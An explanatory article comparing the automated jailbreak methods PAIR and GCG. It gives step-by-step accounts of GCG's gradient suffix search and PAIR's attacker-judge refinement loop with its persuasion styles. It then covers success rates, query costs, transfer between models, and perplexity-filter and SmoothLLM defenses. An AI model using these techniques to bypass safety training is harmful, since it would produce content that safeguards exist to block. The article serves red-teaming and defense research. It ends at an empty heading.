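# PAIR and GCG jailbreaks compared, and what they imply for safety training

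## How the PAIR and GCG attacks work

PAIR and GCG are automated methods for jailbreaking large language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which appeared in July 2023, searches for a short string of text, usually gibberish, that jailbreaks a model when added to a harmful request. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) followed in October 2023 and uses one language model to write readable prompts that jailbreak another.

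### Tokens, refusals and access

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

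Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, some of it harmful, and will reproduce harmful material unless something stops them. Developers therefore use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests using human ratings of replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or example replies. This makes the model much more likely to refuse a request for, say, bomb-making instructions, but it doesn't reliably remove the underlying knowledge, so a jailbreak may still elicit it.

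An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. In 2023, anyone could get white-box access to Meta's Llama-2 by downloading it, but OpenAI offered only black-box access to GPT-4.

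### Why there are two methods

Before GCG, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, trying elaborate scenarios on a chatbot and sharing the ones that worked. Other researchers had reported that they could not get reliable attacks from automatic search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which automated the process and worked well on the open models of the time.

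*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which was meant to be as readable as handmade jailbreaks and as automatic as GCG. Handmade jailbreaks take human time and creativity. GCG needs no human in the loop, but people can't make sense of its output, and it has to run the model a very large number of times. The paper presents PAIR as a stress test for models that might be used where safety matters. Some of the same group also built defenses against jailbreaks. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), follows its chapter on PAIR with one on a defense called SmoothLLM.

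Patrick Chao, the first author, was a doctoral student in statistics at the time and described his interest as making language models "smarter and safer". *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* (2024), a Penn statistics thesis whose topics match Chao's papers, describes the aim as making sure that models are robust and "align with human intentions". By October 2025 a Patrick Chao, most likely the same person, was at OpenAI and had co-written *GDPval* (2025) with Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, a benchmark of economically valuable work tasks.

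### GCG: searching for a suffix

GCG adds a suffix, 20 tokens long in the standard set-up, to the harmful request and changes only that suffix during the search.

To improve the suffix, GCG scores how likely it makes the model to begin its reply with a short opening that agrees to help and restates the request. The score leaves the rest of the reply open. Zou and colleagues saw two problems with scoring the probability of one particular harmful text instead. A request usually has many possible answers, so the model may be more likely to give one that the attacker didn't write down, and the score would also tie the suffix to a single request. Scoring only the first word of the reply fails because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

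The score is a loss, meaning a number that the search tries to make small:

L = −log p(target | prompt)

Here the prompt is everything the model reads, including the request and the suffix, and the target is the affirmative opening. Since the probability of the opening is a product over its tokens, the loss is a sum with one term for each token:

L = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | prompt, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

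If the model assigns the opening a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms). The loss falls to about 0.69 when the probability is one half, and to zero when it is one.

GCG works on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing to a request will go on to comply. Zou and colleagues described an affirmative start as switching the model into a kind of "mode". Later research at Princeton supports this assumption. According to Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the rest is safe, because safety training mostly affects those tokens. Princeton Engineering identifies the underlying paper as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Mittal, Henderson and five co-authors.

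Minimizing the loss is hard because tokens are discrete. There is nothing halfway between two words, so the search can't slide smoothly towards a better suffix. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of length 20. Even changing one token at a time leaves 640,000 options at every step, far too many to try. GCG uses gradients to cut these down:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each suffix token. To make this possible, it represents a token as a long list of zeros with a single one marking its place in the vocabulary. The gradient then gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token took over the position.
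2. At each of the 20 positions it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. That makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random, and the model scores each one. This means running the model on the prompt with that one token changed and computing the true loss. The step is necessary because the gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing one word with another is not a tiny change.
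4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss, throws away the other 511 and goes back to step 1.

Zou and colleagues ran this loop 500 times, scoring 256,000 candidates in total. The algorithm compares the candidates only with one another, not with the current suffix, so a step can replace that suffix with a worse one.

GCG closely resembles an earlier method called AutoPrompt, which also used gradients to shortlist tokens and then scored the candidates exactly. AutoPrompt picked one position in advance and tried swaps only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. With this small change and the same number of scored candidates per step, GCG got Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, to output 88% of the target harmful strings exactly, up from 25% with AutoPrompt.

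A low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, because the model might agree in its first sentence and then produce nothing harmful. For harmful requests, as opposed to exact strings, Zou and colleagues therefore looked at the replies and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which sometimes took human judgment.

The suffix described so far is built for one request on one model. The universal version looks for a single suffix that works on many requests. It scales each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, adds the gradients up to make the shortlist, and then picks the swap with the lowest total loss. Zou and colleagues found that the search works better when it starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on all the earlier ones. They used 25 requests in the search, then tested the finished suffix on others.

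GCG can also add up losses across several models, to find a suffix that works on models outside the set, including ones whose weights the attacker can't get. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes against two sizes of Vicuna together, and in another run added two sizes of Guanaco, a second open model. Combining gradients is straightforward only if the models share a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the entries in their gradients refer to different tokens.

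### PAIR: one model writing prompts for another

PAIR has no loss function. Chao and colleagues define its goal as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target model's reply to P. JUDGE is a classifier that takes the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

The attacker is a second language model, the open model Mixtral 8x7B in most of the PAIR experiments. Its system prompt contains the harmful objective, a persuasion strategy, a format for its answers and some worked examples. In each round, the attacker writes a short assessment of what went wrong last time and what to change, then a new prompt. The target receives only that prompt, in a fresh conversation. The judge then scores the reply. If the score is 1, the search ends and PAIR returns the prompt. If it is 0, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's conversation history,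 and the attacker revises the prompt.

Chao and colleagues tested the importance of two parts of PAIR by removing them in attacks on Vicuna-13B. Without the written assessments, PAIR's success rate fell from 93% to 87%. Without the worked examples, it fell to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less inventive. The examples therefore seem to have mattered more than the written assessments, at least with the attacker models of the time.

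GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacker than Mixtral or even the much smaller Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered, and that open models are easier to keep to the required answer format.

The judge has a lot of influence on PAIR's results. Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority view of three human annotators on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often, 88% of the time, but the researchers chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, because anyone could reproduce the results and because it mistook only 7% of harmless replies for jailbreaks. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. When the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR continues after it has already succeeded, which wastes queries and can turn a success into a recorded failure. A false positive ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work.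 Since PAIR can consult the judge dozens of times on a single request, even a modest false positive rate gives it many chances to stop by mistake.

Each attacker follows one of three persuasion styles, which Chao and colleagues took from work by Yi Zeng and co-authors on persuading language models to break their rules:

- Role-play puts the request inside a fictional scene.
- Logical appeal argues that answering is reasonable.
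- Authority endorsement leans on a respected person or institution that supposedly supports the request.

PAIR normally runs all three side by side. When Chao and colleagues tried them separately on Vicuna, role-play was the strongest, accounting for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks, and authority endorsement was generally the weakest.

PAIR divides a limited number of queries among N parallel conversations, or streams, of up to K rounds each, so a run sends the target at most N × K queries. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of 3 rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. In their tests on Vicuna, most successes came in the first or second round. Extra rounds helped less and less, and beyond 50 rounds performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

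PAIR's name, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is slightly misleading, because a stream of three rounds has only two chances to refine a prompt. Much of the method's strength seems to come from having a capable attacker model start afresh 30 times. But Vicuna was an easy target, and refinement may matter more against a model that is rarely jailbroken on the first attempt.

### One request through both methods

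Take a placeholder, request X, which the target refuses when someone asks directly. The details of both runs below are invented.

GCG begins with request X followed by a suffix of 20 filler tokens. The target opening is a sentence agreeing to do X. The loss is 14, so the model gives that opening a chance of less than one in a million. GCG computes the gradients, shortlists 5,120 token swaps and scores 512 of them. The best one changes the suffix's seventh token and lowers the loss to 13.6. The next step changes the fifteenth token, and the one after that changes the seventh again. A few hundred steps later, the suffix is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, and the loss is 0.9, which means a chance of about 40%. Request X is unchanged. The attacker then lets the model write a full reply and checks whether it contains the requested content.

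PAIR begins with 30 streams, some for each persuasion style. In one of the role-play streams, the attacker presents X as part of a story. The target declines and explains that X is dangerous, and the judge returns 0. The attacker notes that the story had too little detail to disguise the request and writes a fuller one. The target goes along with the story but leaves out the harmful part, so the judge again returns 0. The attacker notes the omission and revises the scene. The target complies, the judge returns 1, and the run ends. The successful prompt is a paragraph of ordinary English, and anyone who reads it can see how it worked.

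GCG and PAIR use very different feedback. At every step, GCG computes a precise score for each of 512 candidates. It needs that precision because swapping a single token usually changes the probabilities only a little. PAIR gets a yes or no and the text of the reply. A numerical optimizer could do almost nothing with this, but a refusal often states its reason, and a language model can read that reason and rewrite the prompt to get around it.

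### What each attack needs, and where to draw the line

GCG needs gradients, so it needs the weights of the model it attacks and a GPU with enough memory to hold that model. It can't run directly against a model available only through an API, so the attacker has to build the suffix on open models and hope that it also works on the target. PAIR needs only query access to the target, along with an attacker model and a judge. All three can run on someone else's servers, so an ordinary computer is enough.

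Chao and colleagues sort jailbreaks into two classes, and much of the field has kept their terms. Prompt-level (or semantic) attacks, such as PAIR, work through the meaning of fluent text. Token-level attacks, such as GCG, optimize individual tokens, and the result is often unreadable. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) still uses this division and classifies both handmade prompts and prompts generated by attacker models as prompt-level.

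Jailbreaks can also be divided in other ways. Zou and colleagues, writing before PAIR existed, contrasted jailbreaks that people craft by hand with attacks that an algorithm finds. PAIR and GCG both belong to the second group. Najmuldeen and Mousavi make a similar distinction in their introduction, between manual prompting and automatic searches that use a model's gradients or output probabilities. PAIR fits neither of their categories, because it is automatic but uses only the text of the model's replies.

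A token-level attack can be black-box, although GCG is white-box. Chao had earlier worked with Maus, Wong and Gardner on a method that optimizes tokens with only black-box access. PAIR and GCG differ in both the readability of their prompts and the access they need, so a gap between their results could come from either difference.

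## Query cost, readability and transfer between models

### Success rates

The main comparison of PAIR and GCG is in the July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against seven models on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), with Llama Guard as the judge. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna, 73% against Google's Gemini-Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It rarely succeeded against Llama-2 (4%) or Anthropic's Claude-1 (3%), and never against Claude-2. GCG needs a model's weights, so they ran it only on the two open models, where it succeeded on 56% of the requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2.

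GCG did better than PAIR on Vicuna when JailbreakBench ran both attacks on the same 100 requests, with the same PAIR settings and the standard version of GCG. The comparison above makes PAIR look clearly stronger on that model.

| Target | PAIR, Chao and colleagues | GCG, Chao and colleagues | PAIR, JailbreakBench | GCG, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
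| GPT-3.5 | 51% | – | 71% | 47% (suffixes from Vicuna) |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 34% | 4% (suffixes from Vicuna) |

The judge probably explains much of the reversal. JailbreakBench used Llama-3-70B, which missed only 5.5% of real jailbreaks when checked against human labels. Llama Guard missed 60.9% in the same check, even more than the 47% that Chao and colleagues had found. A judge that misses jailbreaks should hurt GCG more than PAIR, because a GCG run produces one suffix to be judged, while PAIR keeps sending prompts until the judge accepts one, up to 90 times. A different judge may also reject some of PAIR's successes, since PAIR selects prompts that satisfy its own judge. This fits the Vicuna figures, where GCG gained 24 points and PAIR lost 19, but not the GPT-3.5 figures, where PAIR gained 20, so something else must have changed as well.

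The choice of requests matters too. In an appendix, Chao and colleagues report an earlier test on 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues compiled for GCG. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama-2 and 98% against Vicuna, compared with 10% and 100% for PAIR. That test used GPT-4 as the judge and gave PAIR a different attacker and fewer streams. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 ranges from 2% to 54% depending on the set-up. The JailbreakBench team attribute their own low GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

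Their judge also makes mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels on two test sets. On the first, which held 400 replies to PAIR, GCG and three other attacks, the best method was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed jailbreaks and false alarms) was 92.5%, while JailbreakBench's method came last with 81.2%. On the second set, which left out refusals and so contained more borderline replies, over a third of the jailbreaks that JailbreakBench's method reported were false alarms. Mu ran this method on a newer Qwen model, so the result applies to its judging instructions, not to Llama-3-70B. Still, judges differ so much that a ten-point gap between attacks in two different papers is very weak evidence that one attack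 works better.

### Counting queries

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" (Chao et al.) reports that PAIR averaged 23.7 queries per jailbreak on GPT-4. It gives a figure of 256,000 for GCG, but the two numbers count different things.

GCG's figure is its fixed budget of 500 steps times 512 candidates, all scored on the attacker's own hardware without the model writing a reply. PAIR's figure is the average number of prompts the target answers in a successful run, so it excludes failed runs, which use all 90 queries. It also excludes calls to the attacker and the judge. Each of these two models runs about once per target query, so the total number of model calls is roughly three times as high.

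The failures are easy to put back. If PAIR succeeds on a share s of requests, and a successful run takes q queries on average, then

average queries per request = s × q + (1 − s) × 90

For GPT-4 this gives 0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90 ≈ 58 queries per request. Dividing by the success rate gives about 121 queries per jailbreak, five times the published average. On Vicuna, where PAIR rarely fails, the figure rises only from 10 to about 22. The same correction raises GCG's figure on Vicuna from 256,000 to about 457,000.

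JailbreakBench reports an average of 51 queries for PAIR on GPT-4, close to the corrected 58. It also reports 88 on Llama-2, where PAIR never succeeded, so its averages must include failures. On Vicuna, PAIR used about 12,000 tokens and GCG used 17 million. GCG therefore uses around 1,400 times as many tokens as PAIR, but 7,500 times as many queries, because a GCG evaluation is much shorter than a PAIR exchange.

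The claimed efficiency advantage of PAIR over GCG also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from October 2023, Chao and colleagues called PAIR a more than ten-thousand-fold improvement, which fits 256,000 divided by 20. In the 2024 version, they reduced this to 250-fold, probably by dividing 5,120 by 20, since the AdvBench appendix of that version lists 5,120 queries per success for GCG. The matching table in the 2023 version has the same success rates but lists 256,000 queries. If this inference is right, the claim shrank because they changed how they counted GCG's queries, not because anyone measured GCG again. With the corrected Vicuna figures, the ratio is about 20,000.

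Time and money are better measures of what an attacker needs. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR takes 34 seconds and $0.026 per jailbreak, while GCG takes 1.8 hours on a GPU, making PAIR about 190 times faster. If a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour, a GCG jailbreak costs about $3.60. That is over a hundred times as much as PAIR, but it would hardly deter an attacker.

GCG also has two advantages that these figures don't capture. An attacker can reuse a universal suffix on any number of requests, while PAIR starts again for each one. The target company also can't see GCG's search, whereas PAIR sends it dozens of failed attempts, which gives it a chance to notice and block the account.

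By 2026 the gap in running time was much smaller, at least for a related kind of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP, a successor to PAIR that branches into several versions of a prompt and drops the weak ones. It used both for prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent carries them out. TAP took about 0.6 hours per run and GCG 1.5. The gap may have been smaller partly because TAP's attacker was GPT-5, a large reasoning model, and the target was an agent using tools.

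TAP was also more effective. In the test version where one injection had to work across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Hofer and colleagues measured success by checking whether the agent had actually sent the email or moved the money, rather than relying on a judge's opinion. TAP did use a model as a judge to guide its search, and nearly half of the successes this judge predicted on Qwen3-4B were failures.

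They also found that TAP's score fell from 45.2% to 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini was the attacker, so the effectiveness of an attack like PAIR depends heavily on how good an attacker model one can get. When they replaced GCG's gradients with random choices of token, GCG did at least as well, scoring around 33% compared with 25% with gradients. Access to gradients therefore helped the attacker very little, at least in this setting.

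### Readable prompts and explanations

Because people can read PAIR's prompts, a safety team can sort them into types and write new ones like them.

A person can read a prompt without knowing why it works. Two stories can seem equally persuasive to a person, yet the target answers one and refuses the other. PAIR's attacker writes down its reasons for each change, but it is guessing, because it can't see inside the target. The reasons don't seem to be essential either, since PAIR did nearly as well on Vicuna without them. Chao and colleagues concede that PAIR may be less interpretable than optimization-based attacks. GCG's loss shows how much each step achieved, and PAIR has no such measure.

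Some GCG suffixes are partly readable. One that Zou and colleagues found contained an instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in front, which is close to what GCG optimizes for. They had the impression that suffixes optimized on several requests and models were more likely to have some readable structure. Hofer and colleagues similarly found an injection that contained a garbled promise to send an email.

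Researchers can also explain how an unreadable suffix works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analyzes more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers blocked particular connections in attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, to see which jailbreaks then failed. The connections between the suffix and the chat's formatting tokens were critical, even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening, such as "Sure", into the model's reply. So the suffixes do more than produce that opening, which is all GCG optimizes for. This analysis gives a better explanation of why an attack works than PAIR's readable prompts do on their own.

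### Transfer

To compare how well the two attacks transfer between models, Chao and colleagues sent the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, unchanged, to other models. PAIR's prompts worked 52% of the time on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini. GCG's worked 57%, 4% and 4% of the time on the same models. GCG had only 56 successful prompts to transfer, so 4% is about two prompts.

PAIR therefore has a large advantage on two of the three models and none on GPT-3.5. The 2023 version of the test showed little difference, with 12% against 10% on GPT-3.5 and 6% against 4% on GPT-4. In that version, PAIR prompts made against GPT-4 did much better than those made against Vicuna, reaching 43% on GPT-3.5. Attacking a more capable target may produce stronger prompts, and PAIR can attack such a target even when it is closed.

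Zou and colleagues had reported far better transfer for GCG:

| GCG suffixes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One per request, built on Vicuna (Chao and colleagues) | 57% | 4% |
| Universal, built on two Vicuna models (Zou and colleagues) | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Universal, built on Vicuna and Guanaco models (Zou and colleagues) | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Three universal suffixes joined together (Zou and colleagues) | 79.6% | 24.2% |
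| Success if any of the above universal suffixes works (Zou and colleagues) | 86.6% | 46.9% |

The highest figures, 86.6% and 46.9%, come from an ensemble, which gives the attacker several tries at each request. Even without the ensemble, a universal suffix reached 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 4% for the suffixes in the PAIR paper. A universal suffix can't depend on the quirks of a single request or model. Zou and colleagues also tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, so later versions may include a fix. Judging could also explain part of the gap. In the JailbreakBench team's check, Zou and colleagues' rule-based judge, which looks for stock refusal phrases, wrongly counted 64% of non-jailbreaks as successes. They also used human judgment, however, so the effect on their results is unclear.

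The PAIR paper's comparison also used GCG in a way that doesn't favor transfer, because it took the suffix from the final step of each run. Zou and colleagues had found that transfer to closed models improved in the first half of a run and then got worse while the loss kept falling, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the models it was optimized on.

Later work found a similar pattern in transfer from one request to another. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes with a high loss, which GCG would normally count as failures, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time. The best of them worked 93.1% of the time, more often than any low-loss suffix. Most suffixes built for single requests on Gemma 2 worked on more than 2% of other requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. An attacker who builds many suffixes and keeps the best will do much better than the average suggests.

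### Why jailbreaks transfer

Chao and colleagues suggest that PAIR's prompts transfer well because they work through meaning. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so they should be vulnerable to the same kinds of persuasion. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't tested in the paper and doesn't account for why GCG did slightly better than PAIR on GPT-3.5.

Zou and colleagues had an explanation that fits that case. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. GCG's success rates in the PAIR paper, 57% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on the other two, are what this explanation would predict. To test it directly, Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of other models and checking whether attacks then transferred better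 to the originals.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a similar test on open models. To measure how similarly two models represent text, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly. They then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models. A jailbreak's strength on the first model and the similarity between the two models both predicted whether it would transfer. None of the very similar pairs showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

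Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding some of the student's own refusals so that it stayed safe. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on the teacher, as did GCG suffixes built on the student, even though the teacher answered no harmful requests during the process. Because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer.

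Their result supports half of the conjecture in the PAIR paper. Shared weaknesses seem to drive transfer, but a prompt doesn't have to be readable to exploit them. *One Leak Away* (2025) offers similar evidence for models that share an ancestor. Its method used only the original model's internal representations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a new fine-tuned version, with about 75% accuracy or better.

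Transfer is still unreliable. Angell and colleagues call it highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training, and cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), by Meade, Patel and Reddy. In the newest GCG results, transfer depended heavily on the pair of models. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. They succeeded 25–36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. TAP, attacking GPT-5 directly, succeeded on only 4.7% of attempts, but with four separate runs it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

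## How well perplexity filters stop each attack

Most GCG suffixes are gibberish, while PAIR writes ordinary English. A filter that blocks improbable text should therefore stop GCG and let most of PAIR's prompts through. Early tests mostly confirm this, but they used attacks made with no filter in place. Attacks that search for tokens do much better when the attacker designs them to get past the filter.

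### How a perplexity filter works

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice between four equally likely tokens at every step. A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt and blocks those above a threshold.

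Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Its perplexity is about 4. An attacker then adds a suffix of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt scores only about 200 because the ordinary tokens pull the average down. If the suffix followed 36 ordinary tokens with the same perplexity as the original four, the whole prompt would score about 9. A threshold low enough to catch that would also block a lot of normal writing. Many filters therefore score short stretches of the prompt, called windows, separately and block the prompt if any window scores too high.

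### Early tests on GCG

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) generated about 1,400 prompts by running GCG on Vicuna and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small and much older model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and the rest scored above 200, except for some that still had GCG's starting suffix of exclamation marks and weren't real attacks.

Ordinary English usually had far lower perplexity than GCG attacks, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Single words and short phrases often scored high, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Because a GCG suffix makes a prompt longer, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in their test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

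In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and one with a 10-token window. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so that only the suffix, not the harmful request itself, could trigger the filter. They measured the perplexity of GCG prompts with five open models. At most 1% of the prompts got past the plain filter, and none got past the windowed one.

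These filters also flagged harmless instructions. The plain filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%, rising to 16% with one of the five scoring models. Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to lose about one in ten ordinary queries. They suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks, or to help find malicious users, instead of rejecting everything it flags.

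### PAIR and GCG against the same filter

Chao and colleagues tested both attacks against a perplexity filter and against SmoothLLM, a defense that adds random typos to the prompt. They set the filter's threshold in the same way as Jain and colleagues, at the highest perplexity among the 100 plain requests in JailbreakBench. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. The GCG results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use suffixes built on Vicuna.

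| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The filter stopped almost all of GCG's jailbreaks, cutting its success rate from 56% to 3% on Vicuna and from 57% to 1% on GPT-3.5. PAIR's success rate fell by only 7 percentage points on Vicuna and 8 on GPT-4.

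The exception is GPT-3.5, where the filter stopped two-thirds of PAIR's jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues don't explain why. A perplexity filter scores only the prompt, so the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were probably stranger text than the ones that worked on Vicuna. Readable text usually has low perplexity, but invented names or odd formatting can raise the perplexity of a prompt that a person can read easily.

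The threshold was also fairly easy for PAIR prompts to pass because it was based on one-sentence requests. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity than paragraphs, since the model has less context for predicting each token. A threshold based on normal prompts as long as PAIR's might have caught more PAIR prompts, though it would probably have flagged more harmless ones too.

### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of GCG suffixes rather than on perplexity. The paper found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. All four researchers who wrote it also worked on PAIR.

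SmoothLLM makes several copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of them; otherwise it returns one of the safe answers.

The vote helps a lot when an attack is fragile. Suppose SmoothLLM uses ten copies, and the attack has a 20% chance of surviving the typos in each copy, independently of the others. The chance that it survives in a majority of the copies, at least six, is only about 0.6%. But if its chance of surviving in each copy is 80%, it survives in a majority about 97% of the time, so the defense barely helps. A few typos don't stop a prompt from setting up a role-play, so SmoothLLM probably does little against PAIR.

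SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success more than the perplexity filter did on all four models. With ten copies of each prompt and 10% of the characters changed in each copy, PAIR's success fell from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. Many of PAIR's prompts must therefore depend on their exact wording more than their readable style suggests. The size of the effect is less certain, because the PAIR paper reports a fivefold drop on GPT-3.5, while Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold drop.

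SmoothLLM runs the model once for every copy, and the typos make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided most of this drop by using the copies only to detect attacks, then answering the original prompt if the vote came out safe.

In an appendix to the July 2024 version of the PAIR paper, the researchers write that, as far as they know, no defense "has yet been shown to mitigate the PAIR attack". That conflicts with the table in the same paper, where SmoothLLM more than halves PAIR's success on Vicuna, and with the June 2024 version of the SmoothLLM paper, in which four of the same people call their result the first demonstration of a defense against PAIR. The claim is probably left over from the first version of the PAIR paper. SmoothLLM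 mitigated PAIR but didn't stop it, and the attack still worked on 39% of harmful requests, which is a serious problem.

### An audit with public jailbreaks

In a more recent test, a perplexity filter caught no jailbreaks. In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly role-plays, personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and added some of their own. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The prompts' perplexity was at or below that of harmless text, so no threshold could have separated the two.

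The figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence. It comes from running 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, and a prompt is equally fluent whichever model receives it. The audit shows only that none of the 100 prompts had unusual perplexity. About nine in ten of the 346 jailbreaks also came from just two models, IBM's Granite 4.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Still, the result agrees with Alon and Kamfonas's 23 misses and comes from a much more varied set of prompts.

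None of the audit's prompts came from PAIR, so the audit doesn't test it. Pratap and colleagues class PAIR with GCG as a token-level attack and say that such attacks produce text with unusual statistics. This description fits neither how PAIR works nor Chao and colleagues' results, in which the filter let through 81 of PAIR's 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. PAIR belongs in the same category as the audit's prompts under Chao and colleagues' definitions.

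SmoothLLM did no better in the audit. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defense and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues suggest that the typos SmoothLLM adds made the model less likely to recognize a request it should refuse. That increase could be partly chance, since they compared 30 pairs of models and defenses without correcting for multiple comparisons. But the audit shows no sign of the large benefit that SmoothLLM had against PAIR. Public jailbreaks that people have reused for months may withstand typos better than PAIR's prompts, which PAIR stopped refining after one success.

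### Static and adaptive tests

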